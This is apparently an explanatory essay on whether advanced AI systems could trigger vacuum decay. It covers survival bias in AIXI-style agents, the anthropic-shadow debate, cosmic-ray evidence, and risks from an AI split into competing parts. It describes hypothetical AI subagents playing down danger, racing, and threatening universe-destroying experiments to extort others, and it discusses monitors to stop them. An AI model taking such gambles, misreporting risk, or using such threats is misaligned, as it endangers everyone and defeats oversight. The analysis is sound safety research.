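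Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that a world assigns to the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. For example, if a world gives a 60% chance of a red light and a 30% chance of a green one, the remaining 10% is the chance that the agent never sees anything again. They proved that an agent that maximises reward treats this exactly as it would treat a permanent state with a reward of zero. If all its other rewards are positive, death is the worst outcome. (If they are all negative, death is the best, a case that a later section takes up.)

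Every risky world has a safe twin, in which the probabilities are scaled up until they add to 1. In the twin of the example, the red light has a chance of two in three, the green light has a chance of one in three, and the agent can't die. A survivor sees the same mix of lights in both worlds. But each percept was slightly more likely in the safe twin, so each one shifts the agent's belief towards safety. If L₁ is the true chance of death in the first round, L₂ in the second, and so on, then after n rounds

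odds of risky world against safe twin = starting odds × (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂)...(1 − Lₙ).

None of these factors can be greater than 1, so the odds of the risky world never go up (Theorem 10 of the paper). Only the agent's death could raise them, and the agent learns nothing after it dies. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because an observer sees only outcomes in which it still exists.

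Theorem 11 shows that as AIXI survives more rounds, its estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it falls towards zero, whatever the true chance is. The estimate falls fastest when a short program can describe the safe twin. An agent that faced a constant 10% risk of death per round would almost certainly die long before it became confident that it was safe, but if it did survive that long, its confidence would be mistaken.

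The agent gains this confidence only about things it has done. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never collects misleading evidence about jumping and still believes a jump might kill it. Only an agent that takes risks and survives becomes sure that it is immortal. An AI that never went near the dangerous physics could therefore fear it indefinitely, but one that approached it in small steps might gradually stop fearing it.

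Martin and colleagues warn that the computable agents people build may behave differently from AIXI. Theorem 11 also depends on AIXI's preference for short programs, but Theorem 10 holds for any agent that updates its beliefs as AIXI does, if the safe twin is among the worlds it considers.

### Twenty lucky trials

Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that a type of experiment is completely safe or that each trial has a 10% chance of setting off vacuum decay. Its estimate of the risk from the next trial is 10% of the probability it gives to the experiment being dangerous, or 5%.

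| Trials survived | Belief that the world is risky | Estimated risk of the next trial | Chance of lasting this long in the risky world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

After 20 trials, an AI in the risky world estimates the risk of the next one at about 1%, but the true risk is still 10%.

The AI's reasoning is correct. If there were 1,000 such AIs, half of them in safe worlds, all 500 in safe worlds would survive 20 trials, along with about 61 of the others, so 11% of the survivors would be in a risky world. An estimate of 11% is therefore correct on average, but far too low for the 61 AIs in risky worlds.

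If the danger were a laboratory fire, an AI in a risky world would probably have had about two fires by now and would know that its world was risky. Vacuum decay destroys 439 of the 500 AIs in risky worlds before they can learn this.

The AI's willingness to continue also grows. If it accepts up to a 6% risk per trial, it will run the first one, because it estimates the risk at 5%. With a limit of 4%, it would never begin. Each survival lowers the estimate, so an AI that runs the first trial will run all the later ones too. If the world is risky, the AI has an 88% chance of destroying itself within 20 trials.

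### Is survival good evidence?

Some philosophers and scientists think that a survivor should trust its own record much less. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. Suppose that each generation has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving each one. In worlds where life survives, only about one generation in 11 will have had an eruption, so the record makes eruptions look 5.5 times rarer than they are. For events that nobody could survive, the record is blank whatever the true rate. In those cases, they wrote, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

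Tegmark and Bostrom apply the same idea to vacuum decay. They argue that the Earth's survival is consistent with a typical region of space being destroyed every 10,000 years and ours having been extremely lucky.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning gets the problem backwards. The figure of 5.5 comes from assuming a true rate and asking what survivors would then see, but survivors know what they see and want to find the rate. They also know that they survived, which is much more likely where eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence exactly cancels the selection effect, so the observed frequency is a fair estimate.

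Suppose a record covers 110 generations and contains ten eruptions, none of them fatal. That exact record is more than a billion billion times more likely if the true chance of an eruption in each generation is one in 11 than if it is one in two. Once we know there were ten eruptions, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence about the eruption rate, because the chance of surviving all ten is the same whatever the rate and so cancels out of the comparison.

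The idea of a shadow gets much of its appeal from a comparison with fishing. A net with six-inch holes catches only big fish, so the catch doesn't show how many small ones there are. Thomas replies that this depends on how the net got its holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, the fact that people exist to read the Earth's record is evidence that the Earth is fairly safe.

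Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no eruptions. Unlike Jack, who lives on Earth, she could have discovered that life there had died out. But they know the same facts about the Earth's history, so Thomas sees no reason for them to estimate the danger differently. He acknowledges that his argument depends on contested views about what people can infer from their own existence.

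The 2022 forum essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a bet to argue that survival is evidence about danger. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive, so you probably have the safer gun. If survival weren't evidence of that, switching guns for the next round would make no difference. But planning to keep the same gun gives you about a 50% chance of living through both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 if you plan to switch.

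According to the essay, the shadow appears only under the special assumptions that there are a great many inhabited planets and that people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. It disappears if people should instead think of themselves as random members of all the observers in their world. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* works through a case in which the Cold War would have ended in human extinction 99% of the time if the hidden risk was high and 10% of the time if it was low. People who start from even odds and find themselves alive after the Cold War should put the chance of a high risk at only 1.1%.

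*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) still defends the anthropic shadow and draws a more worrying conclusion from it. If luck has hidden the true danger, a catastrophe could be long overdue, and unexpectedly small human actions could set it off. If this applies to the vacuum, an experiment could trigger its decay.

The critics have the better argument, so the AI in the table is right to believe what it does after 20 trials. That doesn't justify an AI testing the vacuum by trial and error. A patient AI would accept a risk of only about 2 in 10 billion to save a year. To be 95% confident from survival alone that a trial's risk was below that, it would have to survive about 15 billion trials. With fewer, it would have to rely on theory or on experiments that had already happened without it.

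### What nature has already tested

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and sometimes two of them collide. In *Vacuum Stability*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut describes how he and Martin Rees asked in 1983 whether future accelerators might set off a vacuum decay. They found that the most energetic cosmic rays had already collided many times in the part of the universe that could have affected us, with energies up to 10¹¹ GeV. That is about ten million times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, and above the roughly 10¹⁰ GeV at which the Higgs field may become unstable.

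Hut later extended the argument to heavy nuclei, which an accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States was going to collide. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), a safety review of that machine by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, compared about 10⁴⁷ similar natural collisions with the 2 × 10¹¹ planned for the accelerator's lifetime. The equivalent of the whole programme had therefore already happened naturally more than 10³⁵ times.

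Strumia thinks even these figures may be far too low. Earlier estimates assumed that cosmic rays are spread evenly through space. But they probably get their energy in small, crowded places, such as around neutron stars with extreme magnetic fields, where the number of collisions could be up to 10⁶⁰ times the usual estimate.

This argument uses survival as evidence, so anyone who believes in the anthropic shadow needs different evidence for its conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation. If regions of space were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their regions were destroyed. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. They calculated that if the average time between catastrophes in a region were less than 2.5 billion years, an observer would have less than a 5% chance of living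 on a planet that formed so late. At a stricter 99.9% confidence level, the average time must be at least 1.1 billion years.

They then used the Brookhaven review's estimate that nature would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. This put the risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

The physicist Adrian Kent disputed both steps. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, points out that the date is informative only about catastrophes that would also stop a planet from forming later. It is not informative about asteroid strikes, for example, because they can only sterilise planets that already exist. Vacuum decay would leave nowhere for planets to form, so the argument still works for vacuum decay, which is the only case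 that matters here.

Kent's other objection does apply to vacuum decay. Under sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review showed only that accelerators are ten times safer than nature, rather than 1,000 times. Most physicists think those assumptions are unlikely, but nobody had given a good argument that their probability is small compared with one in a trillion, as the limit requires. Kent also thinks it highly contentious to call such a risk reassuring, given the size of the loss. A patient AI would accept a risk 200 times as large to save a single year.

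Thomas sees no need to correct for the shadow and uses all the evidence directly. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, and a region would have less than a 5% chance of lasting that long if the average time to decay were under 4.5 billion years. Both limits are far weaker than the vacuum's calculated lifetime of about 10¹⁶¹ years, but they don't depend on the Standard Model being right at energies that nobody has tested.

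This evidence covers only collisions that have happened in nature, and two particles hitting each other is very different from 1,000 Higgs bosons converging on one point. Strumia estimates that each extra particle makes a collision rarer by a factor of at least (E/10 GeV)⁵, where E is the energy of each particle. At 10¹⁰ GeV, that factor is 10⁴⁵. Three cosmic rays may have met at such energies somewhere, but 1,000 never have. *Destroying the universe* therefore calls experiments that arrange many-particle collisions "totally unconstrained" by the cosmic-ray evidence.

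The evidence has other gaps. Two-particle collisions at the Planck energy, which might make tiny black holes, are untested. Many physicists assume that the early universe was hot enough to have tested the Higgs vacuum, but direct evidence confirms temperatures only up to a few thousandths of a GeV. Seeing a small black hole evaporate would be much more useful, because it would shrink through the masses at which it is most likely to trigger decay, and we wouldn't be here if it had done so. Astronomers have not confirmed any such observation.

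### A theory that leaves out decay

An AI needs a theory to judge the danger of an experiment that has no natural counterpart. Scientists generally prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, and AIXI does so by definition. Suppose two theories of physics agree about everything that happens naturally, from supernovae to the interiors of black holes, but the more complex one predicts vacuum decay in an artificial situation that has never occurred, while the simpler one has no vacuum decay. Since observing nature couldn't distinguish them, the AI might adopt the simpler theory and destroy itself by running the experiment.

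How serious this is depends on how much weight the AI gives the theory it considers less likely. AIXI halves a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. If the theory with decay is 20 bits longer than its rival, it gets about a millionth of the rival's weight. Even if the longer theory predicts certain disaster, AIXI would then put the experiment's risk at about one in a million. That is still about 5,000 times too high for a patient AI that would gain only a year. The longer theory would have to be about 33 bits longer before such an AI could ignore it. If the experiment would make the AI's future 1% better, seven bits would be enough.

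An AI that kept the less likely theory in its calculation would therefore keep much of its caution, at least when the gain is small. An AI that used only the best theory would have none. Human scientists often do this, usually without harm, because a wrong theory eventually leads to a wrong prediction that somebody notices.

A preference for simplicity can also make an AI more careful. The simplest assumption is that the Standard Model stays correct far beyond the energies tested so far, since new particles would complicate it, and the Higgs vacuum looks metastable only under that assumption. *Destroying the universe* gives this simplicity as one reason for its 80% credence that the extrapolation holds well enough to leave the vacuum's predicted stability unchanged. The preference is dangerous when a trigger depends on physics nobody has worked out, especially quantum gravity, where an elegant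 theory could leave out decay without anybody knowing.

Designers could require an AI to weigh unlikely theories by how much would be at stake if they were true. This would address other unknown dangers as well as vacuum decay. It would also be better than forcing the AI to reject any theory without vacuum decay, which would give it worse physics, since our vacuum may be stable, and would do nothing about the other dangers.

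### Forgetting that it can be destroyed

An AI could have the right physics and still leave itself out of its model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its surroundings. AIXI is an extreme example. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a video game player who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player.

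The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that AIXI would eventually "drop an anvil on its own head", in a common paraphrase, because it can't represent an outside event changing its own computations. The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* attributes this to AIXI having no model of itself. AIXI considers only worlds that a computer program could simulate, and no program can carry out AIXI's own calculations, so none of those worlds can contain AIXI.

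An agent that made this mistake might set off a vacuum decay out of curiosity. But the definition of death from Martin and colleagues shows that the problem is less severe than it sounds. AIXI can't represent an anvil breaking its mind, but it can represent a world in which percepts stop after an anvil falls, so it could avoid the anvil without understanding why the percepts would stop. Similarly, many people who believed that their minds were separate from their bodies still avoided cliffs.

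It would still be hard for such an agent to learn which events stop the percepts. It could learn about ordinary damage from mild cases. If engineers interfered slightly with its hardware and its actions went wrong in predictable ways, it could infer that heavier interference would be worse. Vacuum decay has no mild, reversible form to learn from, so the agent would have to reason from physics that the bubble destroys atoms and that its own hardware is made of them.

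The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter found that such an agent can fail at very easy tasks. In one, the world repeats the agent's last action back to it, but the agent may never reliably learn this rule if an opponent chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself.

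For worlds without randomness, they fixed the failure by rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1. Martin and colleagues use the same rescaling to turn a risky world into a safe version of it. After this fix, the agent's probabilities would no longer fall short of 1, and that shortfall was what represented its death. The agent would therefore need another way to represent death, such as a state with zero reward.

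A more elaborate design, reflective AIXI, lets the agent consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this resolves the problems they found, but the design still assumes unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show how a real AI would come to understand its own fragility.

An AI trained on human writing would at least have read that computers break. Its reason for being careful may matter more. An AI that wants only to keep running would lose its whole reason for restraint if it wrongly believed it would survive vacuum decay. Even with that mistake, an AI that wants a monument to stand would still have a reason to be careful, as long as it understood that a vacuum decay bubble would destroy the monument.

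### Choosing the experiment that looks safest

Even an AI with good theories and a good model of itself can misjudge risk when it compares many options. Suppose it is considering 100 experiments, each with a true risk of 1%. Its estimates are unbiased but rough, typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. If it picks the experiment with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about 3 in 100,000. The AI will believe the experiment is very safe, although it is the one whose danger the AI most underestimated.

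The error shrinks if some of the experiments really are safer than others. If the true risks vary as widely as the AI's errors in estimating them, about half of the chosen experiment's apparent safety advantage (measured in factors of ten) is real. That experiment is then safer than average, but still about 60 times as dangerous as the AI thinks.

An AI can correct for this by moving its lowest estimates back towards the average. To do so, it has to know how large its errors usually are, which people normally learn by comparing predictions with results. Weather forecasters can check yesterday's forecast against today's weather. An AI estimating the chance of vacuum decay has no failures to compare with its forecasts, so it would have to judge its accuracy from other kinds of prediction, which may be easier to get right. The same selection can happen when many agents make separate estimates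 and the most optimistic one acts, as the next section explains.

### Would a superintelligence work out the theory first?

A natural reply to these worries is that an AI able to build a trigger would understand what it was building. It could not produce a converging wave of 1,000 Higgs bosons by accident, and if it could produce one deliberately, it would have calculated what happens at the centre.

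Understanding the physics might then tempt the AI to go ahead. Strumia speculates that a bubble of true vacuum could be used as a source of energy. Particles become extremely heavy inside the bubble, so intense beams striking it from all sides could in principle contain it. In one version of the calculation, a bubble smaller than an atomic nucleus would release about 10²⁸ joules. Closing it again would take at least as much energy, but might leave a small black hole that could generate power for a long time. Whether the beams could contain the bubble depends on how deep the new vacuum is. If its energy density were close to the Planck scale, the bubble would be uncontrollable.

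According to Strumia, an AI could in principle learn the depth, rather than guess it, by colliding a few particles at very high energy, which is safe because it has almost no chance of making a bubble. This is the best support for the reply, since it describes a way to measure the danger with almost no risk of triggering it.

According to *Destroying the universe*, several other questions could be settled without a dangerous experiment. The physics of converging Higgs waves is in principle well understood, and theory should be able to determine whether black holes trigger decay. Better measurements of the top quark could show whether the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum, though probably not before the early 2030s. But the result of two particles colliding at the Planck energy will probably remain unknown for the foreseeable future, according to the essay.

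The reply is weakest for Planck-energy collisions. They mainly require an enormous accelerator, whereas a converging Higgs wave requires detailed understanding. An AI could know how to build the accelerator without a theory of quantum gravity, and might build it to find out what happens. Routes through quantum gravity also account for most of the essay's 25%.

A patient AI could still wait until it had the theory, since a year's delay uses up only about one five-billionth of its future. But it would decide how long to wait using the same beliefs that may be wrong. If it thinks an experiment has a 1% chance of destroying everything and research could remove the danger, it should be willing to spend up to 50 million years on that research. If it thinks the risk is one in a trillion, it should be willing to spend less than two days.

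An impatient AI has even less reason to wait, and AI models have already discounted evidence that their actions had real effects, as a later section describes. The AI's caution therefore depends largely on whether it allows for errors in its own theory. If it saw even a one-in-a-million chance that the theory was wrong and the experiment fatal, up to 5,000 years of checking would be worthwhile.

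## What if the AI consists of competing parts?

An AI that fully understands vacuum decay could still trigger it if the AI doesn't act as one agent. A subagent is a part, copy or colony of an AI that makes its own decisions and may want different things from the rest. Every subagent would share the AI's fate, but a gamble that looks good to one of them can be terrible for the AI as a whole.

### How one AI becomes many

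A singleton has no rivals at first, but it could create some by copying itself. The copies can start out identical, since they can check one another's files for errors, but they begin to differ once they learn from different experiences. Even exact copies can compete if each one's goal refers to itself. An AI that wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, as in Salib's example, gains nothing from metal that a copy bends.

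An AI might also divide its work among specialised systems and give each one its own target. Suppose one system designs faster ships and another looks after safety. If the AI rewards the design system only for speed, that system has a reason to favour a dangerous experiment and play down the danger, much as a sales department might play down a product's faults.

Distance can divide an AI even if all its parts start with the same goals. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a colony on one side would wait about 200,000 years for an answer from the other. It would have to make most decisions alone, and its goals might drift.

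Competition between colonies could also favour the parts that care least about anything except spreading. If an error led one copy in a million to found 1% more colonies per generation than the others, its descendants would be as numerous as all the rest after about 1,400 generations. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith uses the name "locusts" for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Carlsmith uses locusts as an illustration and leaves open how realistic they are. A locust might also accept a high risk of vacuum decay in return for faster ships.

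### Private gains and a shared loss

The formula for a single AI's acceptable risk also works for a part of one. Let the AI's whole future be worth V, and let k equal parts own V/k each. One part can run an experiment that brings it a gain g, which it keeps for itself. If the experiment sets off a decay, nothing survives, but the part that ran it counts only its own loss of V/k. Its acceptable risk is therefore

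g / (g + V/k).

The table uses V = 1 and g = 0.001, a gain of one thousandth of the whole future.

| Number of parts | Acceptable risk for each part | Chance that everything survives if every part runs one experiment at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 91% |
| 100 | 9% | less than 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 50% | effectively zero |

Dividing an AI doesn't always make it reckless. If each part can improve only its own share of the future by 0.1%, then g shrinks along with V/k, and every part accepts a risk of 0.1% however many parts there are. A part becomes reckless when it can win something large compared with what it already owns.

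A part could do that by taking from the others. Suppose faster ships would let one part claim galaxies that other parts would otherwise have settled. The AI as a whole would gain nothing from this and should accept no risk for it, but the part might still accept a 9% risk.

The parts could often do better by bargaining. Suppose one of the 100 parts wants to run an experiment with a 5% risk. By its own estimate, it gains about 0.00045 on average, while the other 99 together lose about 0.05, about 110 times as much. The others could compensate it for not running the experiment, and every part would be better off. Carlsmith thinks coordination is the natural remedy for losses like this, because every party wants to avoid them. But he thinks nobody could make such a deal with a locust. An AI that wants paper clips would slow down in exchange for enough steel, but a locust would only use the steel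 to go faster.

### One mistaken part is enough

Parts that want exactly the same thing can still disagree about the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which everyone cares about the common good and anyone can act alone. Each member estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some random error. If the action is in fact harmful, and each of N members wrongly approves it with probability p, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

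1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If 100 parts each have an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63%. To bring that down to 1%, each part could be wrong only once in 10,000 times.

The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. The problem can arise even when the group's members are unselfish and unbiased and their average estimate is very accurate, because the most optimistic member decides.

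The unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can reverse the action. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two. Their descendants damaged large areas of farmland. Vacuum decay would also spread by itself after one person's decision, but far faster and with no chance of recovery.

Bostrom and colleagues describe several remedies:

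- Members can share their evidence before anyone acts.
- They can hold a majority vote. If 100 parts each have an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that more than half of them wrongly approve is almost zero.
- They can let one member decide for everyone. Choosing the tallest would do, and among colonies it could be the oldest. The chance of a mistake would then be 1% instead of 63%.
- Each member can ask what its evidence would mean if it were the only one in favour, and demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, two agents should act only if the estimated benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four agents only if it is at least 1.

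A vote across the Milky Way would take up to 200,000 years, but by Ord's figures a patient AI would lose only about 0.004% of its future by waiting that long. A vote among all the galaxies within reach would be impossible, because the most distant colonies could never send their votes home. Those colonies would have to rely on a rule that the AI set before they left, or on stricter standards of evidence.

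The choice of voters matters too. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among only those able to act may favour action, because members who thought the action was a bad idea may never have developed the ability. If only the colonies that had built enormous accelerators could vote on using them, they would probably vote in favour.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in all agents, since agents who understand it can compensate by acting more cautiously. This is a good reply for a superintelligent AI, whose parts could easily do the arithmetic. It doesn't cover parts that act for private gain, because a part that accepts a 9% risk for its own benefit has made no mistake.

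The remedies also depend on the parts making different mistakes. If all 100 parts rely on the same theory of physics, and that theory leaves out vacuum decay, they will all vote to go ahead.

An AI could instead require all its parts to agree before any of them ran an experiment. The curse would then work in reverse, because a single overcautious part could block a good experiment. But a patient AI would lose little by waiting.

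### Risk that adds up across colonies

Spreading out usually makes a civilisation safer. If ten planets each have an independent 1% chance of a deadly asteroid strike in a given century, the chance of losing all ten is one in 10²⁰. Vacuum decay reverses this, because one accident anywhere nearby would destroy every planet. If each of the ten planets has an independent 1% chance of setting off a decay, the chance that all ten are lost is almost 10%.

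JordanStone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, quotes Ord's calculation for a galaxy with 100 billion settled star systems. Each century, the galaxy would face 100 billion centuries' worth of any risk that nobody can defend against. If each system had a one in a trillion chance per century of triggering a decay, the chance of a decay somewhere in the galaxy would be about 10% per century and 95% within 3,000 years. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion years, each system's chance would have to be below one in 10²⁰ per century.

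*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an earlier post by JordanStone, concludes that an eventual disaster is almost certain if such risks are real and no one governs the colonies. That follows if the risk stays constant, but the risk might fall. If the whole galaxy faced a 1% risk in the first century and the risk then halved every century, the total would never exceed 2%. Better physics or institutions might reduce it that quickly.

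The number of colonies able to trigger a decay matters more than the total number of settlements. If a trigger needs a galaxy's resources, no single star system can build one, and the Milky Way would contain at most one actor able to do so, even after 100 billion settlements. If a converging wave of Higgs bosons would work, the accelerator would fit inside a single star system, and many systems might eventually build one. The accumulation argument is therefore strongest if triggering a decay is fairly easy, which most physicists who have considered the question doubt.

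According to JordanStone, Ord thinks that settling space lowers a civilisation's risk up to a point and then raises it. An AI worried about both local disasters and vacuum decay would want enough colonies to survive a local accident, but few enough to supervise.

### Racing for a prize

Parts of an AI might compete for something only the first to arrive can have, such as control of an unsettled group of galaxies. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice*. They were mainly thinking of teams trying to build the first powerful AI, but they suggest using the model for other races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

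In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. If it fails, there is a disaster, which every team values at zero.

A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

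Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth e times the safety level, because a rival would otherwise have won with the same precautions. But there are n teams, and in the 1/n of races that this team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

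safety level = μ/(en).

At that level, no team can do better by changing its own precautions while the others keep theirs. If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
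|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

This model already includes shared fate, and the teams still cut their precautions. Each team bears the full loss from a disaster, but it also gives up part of the prize by being careful, and the others will take risks whether or not it is careful.

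The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and, in most cases, when there are fewer of them, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects. It is also safer when skill matters more relative to cutting corners, which the model represents as a higher μ. If μ were 2, two bitter enemies who knew neither their own capability nor each other's would take full precautions.

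Knowledge of the teams' abilities also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes extra risks to compensate, and a team that knows a strong rival is close behind can't be careful without risking its lead. The parts of one AI would probably know a lot about each other's abilities because they would share a design. This knowledge could help them check that everyone was keeping an agreement, though, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

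The parts of an AI would probably be less hostile to each other than competing nations or companies, but if there are many parts, that may not be enough to make the race safe. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. So 100 parts with an enmity of only 0.05 would run the same 80% risk as five teams with an enmity of 1. The race between the 100 parts would be perfectly safe only if their enmity were 0.01 or lower.

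These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one prize and no bargaining, and it assumes that every team has to race. Enmity could also exceed 1, meaning that a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out. The next section discusses agents that want destruction for its own sake.

### Threats to destroy everything

One part of an AI could also use the danger of vacuum decay to make demands of the others. Shared fate makes this threat powerful, because the others would be destroyed too. It doesn't prevent the threat, because the part making it loses nothing if the others give in.

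Carrying out the threat would destroy the threatener too, so the others might not believe it. To make the threat believable, the threatener can build a machine that carries it out automatically unless the others comply. The threatener can also threaten a small chance of disaster instead of a certain one. Creating a shared risk and raising it until the other side gives way is called brinkmanship.

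Suppose that one of 100 equal parts sets up such a machine and demands 9% of the whole future. If the others refuse, the machine will run an experiment with a 10% chance of setting off a decay. The other 99 parts would lose 9.9% of the future on average by refusing, so they do better by giving in. The threatener owns 1% of the future, so it would lose only 0.1% on average if they refused. It therefore gains on average from making the threat, even if the others refuse 98 times out of 100.

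Large parts can fall into the same trap. Suppose that two parts each own 45% of the future and dispute the remaining 10%. Winning the dispute would raise a part's share to 55%, so it would accept a total risk of up to about 18% if it expected the other to back down at that point. If both expect this, the risk keeps rising.

A threat works less well if nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible. If the 99 parts accept the estimate in *Destroying the universe* that there is only a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger a decay, the machine in the example poses a 2.5% risk to them. They should then give up no more than about 2.5% of the future.

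Refusing every threat is a better defence if the others can convince a would-be threatener that they will always refuse, because it would then have nothing to gain by making a threat. But if it doubts their resolve and sets up the machine anyway, sticking to the policy means accepting the 10% risk.

Normally a small part of an AI could do only limited damage, and the rest could overpower it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk points out that vacuum decay might allow agents with few resources to destroy everything unless somebody polices every region. This matters only if a small part could build a trigger with its own resources or seize one that somebody else has built.

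According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher Phil Torres has argued that settling space would make catastrophic conflict so likely that every second of delay is desirable. An AI that sends out copies of itself starts with an advantage over human settlers, who already disagree about a great deal. Whether it keeps that advantage depends on how much the copies can be expected to agree after millions of years apart.

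### Would identical copies act as one?

If the copies all want the same thing, and the goal doesn't refer to any particular copy, there are no private gains. A copy that wants as many paper clips as possible, whoever makes them, has a stake in the whole future. In the example with 100 parts, it therefore accepts a 0.1% risk, just as a single agent would.

Even copies with selfish goals might restrain themselves if they reason alike. Suppose each of 100 identical copies could gain 0.001 for itself by running an experiment with a 1% risk. That risk is well within the 9% limit for a copy considering only its own experiment. But if one copy decides to go ahead, the others will presumably do the same for the same reasons. With all 100 experiments run, there is a 37% chance that anything survives. Each copy would expect to end up with about 0.004 instead of the 0.01 it has now, so it should refuse.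 If each copy assumes that the others will choose as it does, its acceptable risk per experiment falls from 9% to just under 0.1%.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to choose this way, because one copy's decision doesn't cause the others to do anything. The argument also weakens as the copies gather different evidence. A colony that has spent a million years alone might have little reason to think its choice reveals what distant colonies will do.

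Copies with a common goal can still take unnecessary risks by duplicating work. If 100 colonies each ran the same experiment with a 0.1% risk, unaware that another had already done it, the combined risk would be almost 10% for a single result. The AI could avoid this by deciding which experiments each colony may run before the colonies depart.

JordanStone adds in a footnote to the 2026 post that if the same program ran every star system, all the systems would do roughly the same thing, so the chance of a disaster would be close to either 0 or 1. Identical copies avoid the unilateralist's curse, which comes from many separate chances of error, but they all share any mistake in the original. An AI that wanted to be careful would do better to give its parts the same goals and let them test different theories of physics.

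JordanStone also suggests that advanced civilisations might come to agree about what matters, because there are moral truths to discover or because they face similar pressures. Even if they agreed only about not risking the destruction of the universe, the danger would be much smaller.

This is less reassuring when the parts belong to a misaligned AI. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent AI could discover moral truths without adopting them. The parts would probably all want the universe to last, but the 100 parts that each accept a 9% risk want that too. To be restrained, they need to care about each other's futures or have an agreement they can enforce.

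### Monitors that travel with the colonies

Commenters on the 2025 post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that AI monitors could travel with settlers and prevent dangerous acts. Another reply argued that humanity would almost certainly create a superintelligence before it settled other stars, and that the superintelligence would already control the colonies. JordanStone answered that the first ships might leave before a superintelligence existed, though later ones could probably catch up.

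The second reply is close to what we already assume about a singleton, which would control every ship before launch and could put a monitor on each one. JordanStone worries that a galactic enforcer would conflict with people's free will, but a misaligned AI wouldn't have that concern about its own colonies.

The task is still demanding. According to the 2025 post, a system of government that prevented every such disaster would have to:

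- spread at least as fast as the settlers;
- resist every attempt to overthrow or evade it;
- know every way of causing a disaster;
- observe any activity that might lead to one;
- have enough power to stop it.

The post compares a system that met the last three conditions to God.

Vacuum decay may be one of the easier dangers to watch for, because the likely triggers, such as an accelerator many times longer than the distance to the Moon, are too big to hide easily. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes a proposal for a widely distributed monitoring system that would look only for signs of dangerous projects, delete everything else it saw, and alert others. JordanStone thinks such a system could draw attention to a project long before construction began.

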